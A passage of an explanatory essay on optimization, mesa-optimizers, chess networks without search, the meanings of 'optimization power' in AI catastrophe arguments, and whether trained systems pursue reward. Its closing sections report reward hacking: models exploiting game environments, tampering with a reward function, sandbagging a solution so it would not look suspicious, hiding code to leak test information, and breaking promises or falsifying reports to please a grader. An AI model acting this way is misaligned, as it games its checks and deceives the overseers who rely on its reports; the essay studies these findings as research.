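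Leela Chess Zero, an open-source engine built on the same design, also trains its policy on the visit counts (Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek, 2025, *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*). After training, anyone can remove the tree search and play the policy's highest-rated move.

Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues (2024), in *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers*, measured the resulting loss in playing strength. They had the programs play each other and calculated Elo ratings, in which a player rated 400 points higher should earn about 91% of the available score.

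| Program | Policy alone | Value alone | With 400 simulations per move |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaZero | 1777 | 1992 | 2470 |
| Leela Chess Zero | 2292 | 2418 | 2858 |

Each program loses several hundred points without search, but Leela's policy alone is less than 200 points behind AlphaZero with search. Much of what the search found is therefore available from the weights.

### A transformer trained on an engine's judgements

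Ruoss and colleagues went further and trained a network that never had its own search. They took 10 million human games from the website Lichess and had Stockfish 16, a leading engine that searches, estimate the chance of winning after every legal move in each position. This produced about 15 billion estimates, which would take Stockfish about 8,864 days on a single processor thread. They then trained transformers, the type of network behind today's language models, to reproduce the estimates. The largest had 270 million weights.

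In fast games on Lichess, the network reached a rating of 2895 against people, which the paper describes as grandmaster level. It could not have done this by memorizing positions, because almost every game soon reaches one that is not in the training data. Against other programs its rating was only 2299, while Stockfish, with the time limit used for the training data, scored 2713. To explain the difference between the network's two ratings, Ruoss and colleagues suggest that people resign lost games that programs play on, that the two groups of opponents are hard to compare, and that programs may punish the network's occasional tactical mistakes more severely.

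The phrase "without search" also needs some qualification. The transformer estimates the value of one move at a time, so the program around it runs the network for every legal move, typically about 30, and plays the one with the best estimate. This counts as search under the definition that requires candidates, scores and a choice, though it looks only at the current move. The team also used Stockfish to choose among the top five moves when the network rated them all above 99%, because the network otherwise tended to switch between different ways of winning.

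Later networks got closer to doing all the work of choosing a move in one pass. In *Chessformer*, Monroe, Eilender and colleagues (2026) trained a network on games in which Leela had searched 600 positions per move. The network used its policy alone, with one forward pass per move, and achieved a rating of 2374. The 270-million-weight transformer scored 2299 in the same tournament and needed more than fifty times as much computation.

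Learning to reproduce a search is not quite the same as learning to play well without one. Miłosz, Duch and Grabowski (2026), in *Beyond Search-Imitation*, point out that visit counts are only a rough guide to the best move for a player who cannot search. The training games also come from a stronger, searching player, so the network playing alone reaches positions that those games rarely cover. They trained the Chessformer network further on games against itself without search. Its accuracy on 100,000 puzzles rose from 93.9% to 94.9%, while its playing strength stayed the same or improved slightly. A version trained only on puzzles made the largest tactical gains in the study, but its playing strength fell by roughly 260 Elo points.

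Miłosz and colleagues also avoid the word "grandmaster" for such networks. The networks' ratings come from fast online games or matches between programs, and nobody has tested them in the slow games needed to settle whether they play at grandmaster level. The only other result Miłosz and colleagues found was a five-game exhibition. *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer* (2026) reports that a Leela network, playing without search, won it 5–0 against a person rated above 2100. The strongest engines still use search. According to *How Reasoning Evolves from Post-Training Data* (2026), Stockfish was rated 3652 and Leela 3444 on a list for computer programs in April 2026.

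All these results concern search in the program around the network. They don't show whether the network does anything like a search within its forward pass, though researchers have reported signs of look-ahead inside a Leela network.

### Behaviour that prediction guides and behaviour that selection shaped

*Optimisation: Selective versus Predictive* (2026) draws a similar distinction between two ways that something can be very good at achieving an outcome. Its behaviour may be guided by predictions about how to achieve the outcome, as when a hacker works out how to enter a secure system. Or a process may have selected the behaviour because it achieved the outcome before, as when bacteria develop resistance to antibiotics. The essay classes AlphaZero, which trains its policy on its own searches, as a mixture.

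The essay then claims that predictive optimizers generalize in ways that achieve their goal, within the limits of their model of the world, whereas the products of selection generalize poorly to unfamiliar conditions. It also claims that predictive optimizers intend their outcomes, while a product of selection can reliably bring about an outcome without intending it. People who overlook selection may therefore see a plan where there is none. They may also underestimate how well adapted something is, because the computation that shaped it happened earlier and somewhere else.

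The claim about intention is useful as a warning, but it holds only in a limited sense for simple searches. A program that searches the game tree of Connect Four chooses moves because they lead to wins, and few people would credit it with intentions beyond that. The chess transformers are a problem for the claim about generalization, since gradient descent produced them and they play well in millions of positions that were not in their training data. They also blur the distinction between search done in advance and search done on the spot. The network that Ruoss and colleagues trained predicts who will win, and the program chooses moves by those predictions, but the network learned to make them from another engine's searches.

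One reader questioned whether gradient descent is a selective process. Natural selection starts from a varied population in which some members leave more offspring than others. Gradient descent has no pool of candidates, no acceptance or rejection, and no competition. The reader also cited research in which evolutionary methods changed a language model differently from gradient descent. Others replied that the two are alike in the ways that matter, because both make local changes with little or no foresight. On that view, the candidates are the small steps gradient descent could take from the current weights.

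The objection is correct about the mechanism, and it is a reason not to apply conclusions about evolution to trained networks without further evidence. But it barely weakens the essay's main point, because past scores shape the result whether training culls a population or adjusts a single network.

### What the search is over

In Millidge's terms, a mesa-optimizer would be a direct optimizer that arises inside an amortised function because solving the problem from scratch was the best way to produce the answers. He thought powerful mesa-optimizers were unlikely because a forward pass has a fixed length and no branching. A reader replied that nobody really knows what structure a direct optimizer needs. Millidge did mention a possible early case, in which language models appear to solve small statistical problems within the forward pass.

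Language models can pick up a pattern from examples in their input without any change to their weights, an ability researchers call in-context learning. If the input contains the pairs 1 → 3 and 2 → 6, followed by 4, a model may answer 12. In *Transformers learn in-context by gradient descent* (2022), von Oswald and colleagues proposed that transformers trained on such tasks learn the pattern by gradient descent on an inner loss built from the examples.

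For these two pairs, the problem is to find a w such that w times the input gives the output. Half the total squared error is

½[(w − 3)² + (2w − 6)²]

At w = 0 its slope is −(1 × 3 + 2 × 6) = −15. One step of size 0.2, chosen here so that a single step is enough, moves w to 3, and the prediction for 4 is 12. The same prediction can be calculated without ever writing down w:

0.2 × [3 × (1 × 4) + 6 × (2 × 4)] = 12

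This adds up the example outputs, 3 and 6, each weighted by the product of its own input and the new input. Self-attention is the part of a transformer that combines information from different places in the input. A simplified, linear form of it calculates weighted sums of this kind, so a single layer can carry out a step of gradient descent. Von Oswald and colleagues report that when they trained simple transformers made only of self-attention, the resulting weights matched their construction.

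The result has limits even in simple settings. *On Mesa-Optimization in Autoregressively Trained Transformers* (2024) proves that a trained transformer carries out one step of gradient descent on a problem of this type if the data meet a certain condition, but that in general it will not perform plain gradient descent.

Where the result does hold, the network comes close to meeting the definition of a mesa-optimizer. It does not compare a list of candidates, but if training counts as a local search over weights, this is a local search over w. However, the network is improving a prediction, measured by how well it fits examples already in the input, whereas AlphaZero's tree search varies the moves and ranks them by where they lead. The calculation above does not represent what will happen after the network gives its answer, so although a person may act on the number 12, the network did not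 select it for that effect.

A proof that some networks fit a line to examples therefore shows that those networks do a kind of inner optimization, but it gives little support to premise 2 of the catastrophe argument, which is about systems that change what they do when something blocks them.

### Telling stored answers from fresh search

One way to distinguish search done in advance from search done on the spot is to test a system on cases unlike those in its training. Mészáros, Reizinger and Huszár (2025), in *Out-of-distribution Tests Reveal Compositionality in Chess Transformers*, trained a transformer to copy Stockfish's best moves, after removing from the training data every position with material that could only come from promoting a pawn, such as a third white queen. It solved 54.7% of puzzles containing such material, compared with 58.8% of ordinary ones. On boards with up to 15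 knights, it made legal moves 90% of the time but found Stockfish's first choice in only 2% of positions.

Mészáros and colleagues also tested the transformer on Chess960, which shuffles the pieces on the back row at the start. Against five deliberately weakened versions of Stockfish, the transformer came third of six at ordinary chess and fifth at Chess960. Against people and programs on Lichess, its ratings in the two games were almost the same, 1550 and 1571. They suspect the ratings were so close because people also depend on remembered openings, whereas Stockfish searches the same way from any starting position. *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess* (2025) similarly reports that the transformer from Ruoss and colleagues falls toward amateur level at Chess960.

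One would expect these drops from amortised systems. But a learned function may generalize well enough to pass, as this one nearly did on the puzzles, and a searching system may fail if its estimates are poor.

Another test for direct optimization is to give the system more computation, because a direct optimizer should improve when it can examine more options. *CHSM8* (2026) includes a clear example in ChessLFM, a chess network that can play with or without a shallow search. Turning the search on raised its rating from 1687 to 2001 Elo and its time per move from 24 to 759 milliseconds. Two of the paper's own networks still beat the searching version slightly more often than not, using a single forward pass per move. Strength alone is therefore weak evidence of search, and improvement with extra time is better evidence.

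This test is hard to apply to a search hidden inside a network, because a given network uses the same number of layers in every forward pass. Ruoss and colleagues did compare networks of different depths with the same total number of weights, since extra layers might allow more steps of an internal calculation. Puzzle accuracy was 55% with 2 layers and about 80% with 8, and it hardly changed with more layers. An internal search could produce that pattern, but so could a function that needs several layers to be accurate.

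A tester can also change the objective. In the chess variant Horde, White has 36 pawns and no king, and Black wins by capturing all of them. The transformer that Mészáros and colleagues trained won some games but came last of six, behind five weakened versions of an engine that supports the variant. Ordinary Stockfish uses search, but it could not have played Horde at all because its programmers built it to look for checkmate. The transformer received the position but not the new rules. The result therefore shows how poorly what one network had learned carried over, but it does not isolate the effect of search.

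A cleaner experiment would include the new objective in the input. If a driver asks for the route with the fewest right turns, a navigation program that accepts such requests can rank the same routes by that measure, but the firm would have to print a new booklet. A network trained on many different requests might also handle this one by generalizing from the others, so the tester would need objectives very different from those in training and would have to check that the network interpreted them correctly.

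## Two meanings of "optimization power" in arguments for catastrophe

The chess transformer that Ruoss and colleagues trained learned from a huge number of Stockfish's estimates, so one could say that a lot of optimization power went into it. One could also say that the network has a lot of optimization power at chess, because it reaches winning positions that a random player would almost never reach. The first statement describes work that other programs did before anyone used the network, and the second describes what the network does in a game. Swapping them does little harm here because both are true. But for the printed route card, the first can be true when the second is false, so an argument that infers the second from the first is missing a premise.

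Both meanings of "optimization power" are well established. The philosopher Nick Bostrom used the term in *Superintelligence* (2014) for the effort that goes into making a system more intelligent. Eliezer Yudkowsky uses it mainly for the capacity to steer outcomes into a small target, which he scores in bits in *Measuring Optimization Power*. Muehlhauser (2012) also treats it as a capacity, suggesting that intelligence could be defined as optimization power across a standard range of environments, with a penalty for using resources.

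Effort and capacity can differ enormously. A commenter on Yudkowsky's essay imagined an AI whose only goal is that a certain coin should not land heads on its next toss. The AI vaporizes the coin, then builds a vast structure around a star to power endless checks that the coin is gone. The outcome still measures at most about 1 bit.

### Effort divided by recalcitrance

Benthall (2017), in *Don't Fear the Reaper*, a critique of Bostrom's argument, gives his formula as

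dI/dt = O ÷ R

Here I is the system's intelligence, dI/dt is how fast it grows, O is optimization power, and R is recalcitrance, the system's resistance to improvement. *Superintelligence 6*, a reading group's guide to the relevant chapter, explains O as the effort that goes into the problem. If a laboratory doubles its effort and the problem gets no harder, the system improves twice as fast. If the remaining improvements are also twice as hard to find, the pace stays the same.

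At first, people supply nearly all of this effort. Benthall adapts a simple model of Bostrom's to show how that could change:

O = αI + β

β is the effort from outside, such as a team of researchers, and αI is the system's own contribution, which grows with its intelligence. Suppose, with invented numbers, that R stays at 1, β is 2, α is 0.2 and the system starts with an intelligence of 1. It then contributes 0.2 of a total effort of 2.2, or about 9%. When its intelligence reaches 10, after about 3 units of time, it contributes as much as the team. Bostrom calls this point "crossover", because from then on the system does most of the work of improving itself. After 10 units of time its intelligence is about 71. If it had contributed nothing, it would have reached only 21.

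Benthall points out that recalcitrance may grow too, for instance because the easy improvements come first. If R is 1 + 0.1I instead of 1, the growth rate in this example is (0.2I + 2) ÷ (0.1I + 1), which always equals 2. The system then reaches only 21 after 10 units of time, just as it would if it contributed nothing to its own improvement.

Bostrom provided no units for any of these quantities. *What is optimization power, formally?*, a post on the online forum LessWrong, reports checking every mention of optimization power listed in the book's index and finding no definition apart from the formula. The post calls that definition empty and finds that Yudkowsky's measure cannot help identify the pace of AI development. This is unsurprising, since Yudkowsky's measure expresses, in bits, how improbable a result is, while Bostrom's O stands for work over time. One reply defends optimization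 power as an informal concept, and a better one than "intelligence", as long as nobody takes it too literally.

### Both meanings in the 2008 debate

The two meanings appeared together six years before Bostrom's book, in a June 2008 blog post by Yudkowsky. *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013) collects this post and others by the two writers on whether an AI could improve itself so quickly that it took over the world. In the post, Yudkowsky describes a mind's power as the ability to "hit small targets in a large search space", which may contain possible futures or possible designs. Jumbling all the atoms of a car would almost certainly produce something useless for travel, so whoever designed the car hit a very small target.

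Later in the same post, he writes that natural selection "exerted roughly constant optimization power on the hominid line", meaning the ancestors of modern humans. Here, optimization power is something a process applies to a lineage. The two uses are related, because the pressure on the lineage comes from evolution's own capacity to optimize, but it would be a mistake to assume that the lineage also has that capacity.

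Yudkowsky's animal examples are good evidence that a heavily optimized thing need not be a powerful optimizer itself, and he does not assume otherwise. Evolution worked on cats for millions of years, and their anatomy is now far more complicated than the cycle of mutation and reproduction that produced it. Yet whatever a cat learns is lost when it dies. A beaver builds dams and a bee builds hives, but neither could work out how to build the other's. Yudkowsky concludes that until recently animal brains had neither general nor cumulative optimization power. Evolution also produced one exception, humans, who can steer a great deal and whom he calls "optimized optimizers".

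He then turns to systems that improve themselves. When evolution produces a better amoeba, the way evolution works stays the same, with "one thingy doing the optimizing, and another thingy getting optimized". Sex was a rare exception because it changed how selection itself operated. An AI that could rewrite its whole design would be a much larger exception, which Yudkowsky compares to folding a graph in on itself. He also describes a labourer pushing a wheelbarrow. At a constant speed, the distance covered grows linearly. If the speed is proportional to the distance already covered, the distance grows exponentially. At 10% per minute, for example, the wheelbarrow moves at 1 metre per minute after 10 metres and at 10 metres per minute after 100. The αI term in Benthall's model has the same effect.

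Yudkowsky considered the objection that each new improvement might take exponentially more rewriting. He replied that roughly constant selection had produced humans without needing exponentially more time for each step. This analogy between evolution improving brains and an AI rewriting its own code supports his conclusion only if improvements become harder at a similar rate in both cases, which he did not show. He did warn that it was "mere analogic reasoning", good at best for qualitative predictions.

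The economist Robin Hanson doubted that the ability to change oneself brings the wisdom to do it well. He also tried to test Yudkowsky's view against history. If changes to the optimizing process matter most, the arrival of human culture should have sped up growth far more than farming or industry did, but Hanson thought the three accelerations were similar in size. Yudkowsky answered that growth in numbers is a poor measure of optimization. A new kind of wolf that hunts 20% better but uses 10% more energy could replace the old kind and leave fewer wolves alive. That answer is fair, but it makes his theory harder to test. Hanson asked why anyone should worry that such a change would cause a future acceleration if none had caused the past ones.

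### From "applied to" to "has"

Someone who doesn't keep the meanings apart could argue like this:

1. Training applies great optimization power to a network.
2. Whatever has great optimization power steers the world toward its target.
3. Therefore the trained network steers the world toward its target.

Premise 1 is about effort, and premise 2 is about capacity. The conclusion seems to follow only because the wording changes from "applied to" to "has". For example, comparing more routes before making the route card would not have helped the delivery firm's van get around the closed bridge.

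A bridging premise would make the argument valid:

- A network to which training applies great optimization power comes to have great optimization power of its own.

This is almost certainly false as a claim about every network. A developer could train a classifier on pictures of cats and dogs for years and get only a more accurate classifier. A defender of the argument therefore needs a narrower premise, for example that long training on varied and difficult tasks will probably produce systems that steer. That premise is a claim about how networks learn, and the size of a training run does not prove it.

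The phrase "the world" in premise 2 raises a further difficulty, which a critic of the word "optimizer" pointed out in an early LessWrong discussion. A program might improve the design of an aeroplane wing by running a fluid simulator a huge number of times. The critic thought that people who hear such a program called an optimizer then imagine it optimizing real wings. To do that, the program would need a model of the real world, a way to connect its symbols to real objects, and a way to get the wing built. The simulated wing could score many bits while the program had no influence outside the simulator. So the bridging premise has to cover where a system's optimization power applies as well as how much it has. The critic also preferred the word "intelligence", arguing that calling something a powerful optimization process already suggests large effects on its surroundings.

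### When a system designs its successor

The two meanings are legitimately connected when an AI system works on improving its successors. Suppose system A designs system B. A's ability to find one of the few good designs among many bad ones is optimization power in Yudkowsky's sense. When A uses that ability to design B, the ability is also part of the effort O in Bostrom's formula. A more capable A therefore applies more optimization power to B, if it spends as much time on the work and good designs haven't become harder to find.

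The design goal can also supply the bridging premise here. If A tries to make B a better designer and succeeds, then by definition B has more of the relevant capacity. Ordinary training on pictures of cats and dogs doesn't guarantee this. But the premise covers only the ability to design AI systems. Someone would still have to show that B can steer events elsewhere, or that it tries to.

*The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* lists some minor early examples of AI contributing to AI research. AI systems have found better algorithms for training neural networks, designed a more efficient way to multiply matrices, helped write code for new AI systems, and run experiments to improve them. A system can do this work without pursuing any goal beyond the task, in which case it adds to the αI term much as a better compiler would.

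The feedback may also be very weak. *Superintelligence 6* gives the example of Google making its search engine 10% faster. If Google's employees spend 0.5% of their working hours on searches, the company saves 0.05% of its working time, so the next improvement arrives about 1.0005 times as fast. The guide describes Bostrom's case for a rapid takeoff as unconvincing. It notes that projects often attract more effort without growing large enough to contribute as much to their own improvement as the rest of the world does.

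Benthall thinks there are stricter limits on what a system can achieve by rewriting itself. He considers a system that makes predictions by Bayesian inference, which means starting with a prior (a set of initial probabilities) and updating it on data. The system could make its calculations more accurate until they were exact, and faster up to the limit of its hardware. But it has no intelligent way to improve its prior, which by definition contains whatever it did not learn from data, and it has to get more data from the outside world.

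Benthall's argument doesn't fully support his conclusion that worry about this outcome is misplaced. We can't tell from a ceiling on accuracy or speed how far below it today's systems are. A system that can buy hardware and run experiments also isn't limited to rewriting its own code. Benthall accepts that the cost of hardware and data depends on the surroundings, and says his case is not decisive.

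### The charge that the argument rests on words

Alex Turner, an AI alignment researcher, made the broadest accusation. His *Dreams of AI alignment* (2024) lists terms that he thinks mislead people about AI, including "optimization pressure", "agents", "outer optimizer" and "mesa objective". He took the idea partly from an old memo about programmers who name a program's main loop UNDERSTAND. The memo's advice was to call the loop something like G0034 and see whether anyone could still be persuaded that it understood anything. Turner wrote that much of the case for accidental catastrophe from AI comes down to "a set of subtle word games", and estimated that he had lost about 3,000 hours to them.

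Several people who replied agreed that the terms are suggestive but denied that the case for risk depends on them. One wrote that evidence of misleading language is hardly evidence that the arguments fail. Turner answered that he hadn't meant the essay to prove the stronger claim, though he did believe it. Another participant wished people would avoid the word "optimization", saying it lets writers skip questions such as which feedback loop raises the quantity, what steps the loop has, and whether it has the same effect each time it runs.

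A third reader proposed a fair way to settle such disputes by replacing the disputed term with the critic's preferred wording and checking whether any step stops working. For "optimization power", the replacements would be "effort spent on shaping the system" and "the system's ability to steer". With these replacements, the three-step argument above fails immediately. Carlsmith's argument is unaffected because he states it in terms of planning. Turner's charge therefore applies to only some versions of the argument and has to be checked one text at a time.

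Grace makes a similar objection about the word "goal-directed". One might expect goal-directed AI because such systems would be useful to customers, because training might produce them by accident, or because a system with inconsistent preferences might have a reason to make itself more consistent. She thinks it is unclear whether these three reasons all favour the same property, let alone utility maximization. She uses "pseudo-agent" for a machine that pushes toward goals without maximizing any fixed measure of value. Exact maximization takes too much computation for any physical system, so every real goal-directed system is a pseudo-agent, and so is every person. The important questions are then how close a system comes to exact maximization and how close it would have to come to be dangerous. She says that both have empirical answers, and that it isn't enough to name a force that pushes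 systems toward maximization.

Even pressure toward consistency may not make an agent's preferences consistent. Grace imagines an agent that prefers apples to bananas, values bananas and oranges equally, prefers oranges to pears, and prefers pears to apples. It notices that it sometimes ranks oranges above pears and sometimes below, so it decides to value the two equally. Its preferences are still circular, because it now values bananas, oranges and pears equally but prefers apples to bananas and pears to apples. Grace suspects that such failed repairs are less common than successful ones, but she does not know.

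The computer scientist Ernest Davis made a related criticism of Bostrom, that he assumes a large gain in intelligence must bring a correspondingly large gain in power. *Davis on AI capability and motivation*, a reply from MIRI, where Yudkowsky works, says this reading is either too strong or, if "intelligence" simply means a certain kind of power, trivial. Defining intelligence as the ability to shape the future removes the gap between intelligence and power, but it leaves doubt about whether training produces intelligence in that sense.

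### Which texts make the slip

Some of the writers who worry most about AI also separated the two meanings. Yudkowsky describes natural selection as a process that started by accident one day, and he never suggests that everything it shaped became an optimizer. Hubinger and colleagues also drew the distinction, but argued that some networks may become optimizers anyway. Arbital's *Optimization daemons* uses "daemon" for a new optimizer that emerges inside a system under heavy optimization, and counts humans as daemons of natural selection. One of its suggested safeguards is to be sure that the optimization pressure is too weak to produce a daemon, which would make no sense if the pressure and the daemon were the same thing.

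The table sorts the main passages by what they do with the two meanings.

| Passage | Meaning of the term | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Hanson and Yudkowsky: most animal brains lacked "generality of optimization power" | Capacity | Keeps the meanings apart |
| Hanson and Yudkowsky: selection "exerted roughly constant optimization power" on human ancestors | Effort | Unclear, because the comparison with AI needs more support |
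| Bostrom's formula, as explained in *Superintelligence 6* | Effort, increasingly the system's own | Argues for a link, but only for self-improvement |
| *What is optimization power, formally?*: looks to Yudkowsky's bits for a definition of Bostrom's term | Both | Conflates the meanings, but infers nothing about trained networks |
| Arbital: strong pressure may produce a daemon | Effort, which may create a capacity | Proposes the bridge as a possibility |
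| MIRI: intelligence as "a specific kind of power" | Capacity | Unclear about how a system would acquire it |

None of these passages explicitly makes the three-step argument. Only one conflates the two meanings, and the sceptic who wrote it noticed that the result did not work. Readers are more likely to make this mistake when they combine the passages. Someone who reads in one text that developers apply ever more optimization power to AI systems, and in another that optimization power is the ability to hit small targets, may draw the argument's conclusion without noticing that neither text argued for it.

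The bridging premise also doesn't specify what the target would be. In Arbital's example, a daemon takes over an AI system and tries to maximize something that used to correlate with available computer memory. Strong optimization produced that daemon, which steers effectively toward a goal that nobody chose.

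## Does the system inherit the objective it was trained on?

The step from "trained to maximize X" to "tries to maximize X" also needs an argument, though many people would expect a network rewarded for winning to try to win, or one rewarded for pleasing people to try to please them. The delivery firm could delete its arrival-time formula after training, and the network would still give the vans directions, whether or not it contains anything like the formula.

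### Adaptations and fitness

Evolutionary psychologists faced the same question about living things. Natural selection favours genes that leave more copies of themselves. Biologists measure this as inclusive fitness, which counts an individual's own offspring and its effect on the reproduction of its relatives. In 1992, John Tooby and Leda Cosmides wrote that "individual organisms are best thought of as adaptation-executers rather than as fitness-maximizers". In a longer passage quoted in LessWrong Wiki's *Adaptation executors*, they explain that selection cannot tailor an individual's behaviour to the particular situation it is in. It can only preserve traits that worked for the individual's ancestors.

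Yudkowsky's *Adaptation-Executers, Not Fitness-Maximizers* (2007) uses taste buds as an example of a product of optimization that lacks the objective it was optimized for. Sugar and fat were scarce 50,000 years ago, and people who liked them left more descendants. A taste bud is a molecular sensor connected to circuitry that makes a person want similar food again, but it does not measure how many descendants that person leaves. Where chocolate is cheap, the same sensor may lead someone to overeat, have fewer dates and leave fewer children. Yudkowsky compares the taste bud to a Phillips screwdriver, which does not reshape itself to fit a flat-head screw because only its designer had the goal of turning screws.

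Contraception is a clearer example. A couple may know how reproduction works, expect contraception to leave them with fewer descendants, and use it anyway. One reader of Yudkowsky's essay argued that organisms maximize their *expected* fitness and fall short only when their expectations don't match reality. On this view, they maximize fitness by executing adaptations, just as Deep Blue maximizes the value of its position by executing instructions. The reader added that contraception can help parents raise a few children who compete better. Others replied that Deep Blue does calculate the value of its position, while people rarely calculate their fitness, and that a theory that covers even people who choose to have no children could explain anything. These replies are convincing about contraception, because the couple's expectations may be accurate.

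Both sides of the argument about AI use evolution as an example. Pessimists point out that evolution selected for one measure over an immense period and produced people, who make plans for food, friendship and status instead of copies of their genes. They conclude that developers should expect AI systems with unintended goals, which is part of premise 3 of the catastrophe argument. Critics conclude that the process does the maximizing, so knowing what it selects for does not tell us what its products want. The two conclusions are compatible, but the pessimists' argument also requires training to produce systems that make plans. Evolution does not always produce planners, since it also produced bacteria and grass.

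Differences between gradient descent and evolution suggest that training could fit behaviour to an objective more closely than evolution did. Evolution changes genes, which guide the growth of a brain that then learns for decades, while gradient descent directly adjusts the weights that produce behaviour. Selection works with cruder information, because a whole life counts only through the genes it passes on, whereas a training program uses each batch of examples to calculate a direction of change for every weight. Developers can also pause training, test the network and rewrite the objective.

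Evolution also differs from AI training in that our distant ancestors had no concept of inclusive fitness, so selection could not favour those who pursued it deliberately. A language model has usually processed many texts about rewards, graders and AI training before its reinforcement learning begins. People's use of contraception is therefore weak evidence that such a model will not learn to pursue its reward.

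### How a reward changes a network

Alex Turner made the critics' case for reinforcement learning in 2022, arguing that reward is not the optimization target of the trained network. He was writing about policy-gradient methods, which include several of the standard ways of training language models with rewards. A policy, π, gives the probability of each action, and its weights are θ. If action a earns reward R(a), the average reward is

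J(θ) = sum over a of π(a) · R(a)

Training should move θ in the direction that increases J. Since the slope of log π(a) is the slope of π(a) divided by π(a), that direction is

∇J = sum over a of R(a) · ∇π(a) = sum over a of π(a) · R(a) · ∇log π(a)

The last expression is an average over the actions the network takes, so a training program can estimate it from a single action. The simplest update is

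θ_new = θ_old + η · R(a) · ∇log π(a)

where η is again a step size.

Suppose the firm's network has one weight, θ, and chooses between the bridge and the ring road. It takes the bridge with probability p = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−θ)), so the slope of log p is 1 − p. If θ starts at 0, p is 0.5. The network takes the bridge, the van arrives early, and the firm gives a reward of 2. With η = 1, θ increases by 1 × 2 × 0.5 = 1, and the probability of taking the bridge next time rises to 0.73. A reward of 1 would have raised it to 0.62, a reward of 0 would have left it at 0.5, and a reward of −1 would have lowered it to 0.38.

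The reward enters this calculation only as a multiplier that sets the size of the change and whether the action becomes more or less likely. The network calculates p from θ, and nothing in it represents R. If the firm freezes the weight and then announces that it will reward only the ring road, the network will still favour the bridge.

Turner proposed replacing the suggestive word "reward" with "cognition-updater". In his main example, a person presses a button whenever a robot puts rubbish in a bin. Each press strengthens whatever computations led to that action, such as recognizing rubbish and reaching for it. If the robot later works out what the button does, it won't necessarily want to press it. A robot that cares about clearing up rubbish might avoid the button, because pressing it would train the robot to press buttons instead.

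Theorems guarantee that certain reinforcement learning algorithms end up with the policy that earns the most reward, but only under conditions such as thorough exploration. Turner observes that a real agent that tried every action would soon destroy itself, so the theorems don't show that it will discover the most rewarding action and come to prefer it. He also argues that selecting for reward equally selects for whatever goes along with it. If a robot earns reward only at the goal, and the goal is the only red object, training selects just as strongly for reaching red objects.

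The derivation proves that reward isn't *by definition* the trained system's target. Turner also predicted that systems trained this way would not mainly pursue reward in practice. The derivation does not prove this, because the same update could strengthen a computation that starts by predicting what will earn reward.

### How a network could come to aim at reward

Some researchers who replied to Turner thought he was attacking a mistake that few people still made. *Risks from Learned Optimization* already relied on Turner's view of training in its account of deception, according to one of its co-authors. Another participant suggested distinguishing the algorithm's target from the policy's target and avoiding the ambiguous phrase "the agent's target".

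The more serious disagreement was about which policies score best. If a grader checks only whether a program passes some tests, a model that does whatever it expects to pass them will score at least as well as one that tries to write a correct program, and better wherever the tests have a gap. Gradient descent should then favour trying to satisfy the grader, if the model understands enough about it. One critic argued that training would avoid this pressure only if the reward matched the intended task perfectly in practice, which is an extremely strong condition. Turner thought that a network usually acquires other motivations first, and that these would then guide what it did and learned.

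Another critic described two networks that choose between a left and a right lever, only one of which gives a reward. The first network gets no input, and policy-gradient training teaches it to pull the left lever. If the reward moves to the right lever after training ends, the network keeps pulling the left one. The second network has a memory and gets its past rewards as input, and the reward switches levers during its training. If the reward moves after training ends, this network might pull the left lever five times without reward and then change to the right one, even though its weights are frozen.

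The same kind of update can train both networks, so the kind of update does not determine whether a trained network will follow rewards. But the second network does not need to search for anything. The critic pointed out that a simple rule, such as changing levers after enough failures, could replace it.

In 2022, Turner argued that a network would learn about reward too late for reward to become its main goal. He later conceded that he had not understood what pre-training implied. A language model already has the concept of reward when reinforcement learning begins, so training can strengthen any tendency to pursue it. Turner came to think reward-seeking more likely than he had in 2022, but still predicted that it would not arise spontaneously from ordinary training. One condition of his proposed test is that the system choose reward without task completion over task completion without reward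 more than 70% of the time across varied tasks. Another is that it try to influence the reward signal itself.

### Evidence from reward hacking

The term "reward hacking" covers behaviour that may or may not involve a goal of getting reward. In specification gaming, a system finds an unintended solution that scores well, such as writing the expected test answers into a program. In reward tampering, it alters the mechanism that produces the score. Most published cases are specification gaming. For example, Bondarenko, Volk and colleagues (2025) told reasoning models to win against a chess engine. *Take Goodhart Seriously* (Maier, Maier and David, 2025) reports that models such as o3 and DeepSeek-R1 often exploited flaws in the chess environment to register a win once they had inferred that the opponent was too strong.

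Tampering has been rarer in experiments. At Anthropic, Denison and colleagues (2024) trained a model on a series of tasks that made cheating progressively easier to learn, then gave it access to its own reward function. The model altered the function in well under 1% of about 33,000 trials. Turner counts this as support for his prediction, though the experiment tested only one way of pursuing reward.

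Models can also try to satisfy a grader without tampering with it. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, call a model reward-seeking to the extent that it represents its grader and adjusts its behaviour to what it believes the grader rewards. They collect several recent examples from other reports. An early version of Claude Opus 4.8 speculated about what a grader would check and tailored its output to that. A Claude Mythos model gained unauthorized access to the correct answers, then submitted a deliberately worse solution because a perfect score "would look suspicious if anyone checks". METR, which evaluates AI models, found that GPT-5.6 Sol hid code in its intermediate submissions to reveal information about the tests. METR detected cheating at a higher rate in this model than in any other public model it had evaluated in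 the same setup.

These cases don't show how the models would have behaved if they had believed something else about the grader. Højmark and colleagues at Apollo Research and OpenAI changed the beliefs directly by training two copies of a model on thousands of fictional documents, such as news articles and company memos. In one copy's documents, the automatic grader rewards completing tasks at any cost, while OpenAI's leadership wants honesty. The other copy's documents reverse these preferences. The documents describe only what the grader and the leadership want, not how AI models behave, so the copies cannot simply imitate an example.

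The reversal is important because a model might otherwise follow the grader for an innocent reason. In early trials, models that learned one authority's preference often inferred that the others shared it. If the grader likes a certain style of code, for instance, perhaps users do too. The documents rule out that inference by setting the authorities against each other. The measure is the difference between the two copies:

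gap = rate of X when the grader wants X and the other authority doesn't − rate of X when the preferences are reversed

The main tests used versions of o3, a reasoning model from 2025, that had no safety training and were saved at different points in reinforcement learning. In one task, the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a file-editing tool that it needed to finish the work. The late version broke its promise 87% of the time if it had learned that the grader rewarded completion and 9% of the time if it had learned that the grader rewarded honesty, a gap of 78 percentage points. For an early version, the rates were 40% and 24%, a gap of 16 points. The same pattern appeared in a second task, where the model could falsify a report.

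They also tested harmless coding style choices, such as single or double quotation marks, in 14 sets of coding tasks. Across four versions of o3, the average preference for the grader over each of the other authorities rose during training, while the gaps in preference between users, OpenAI's leadership and European Union law changed comparatively little. The rise was clear in two of the four main sets and uncertain in the other two.

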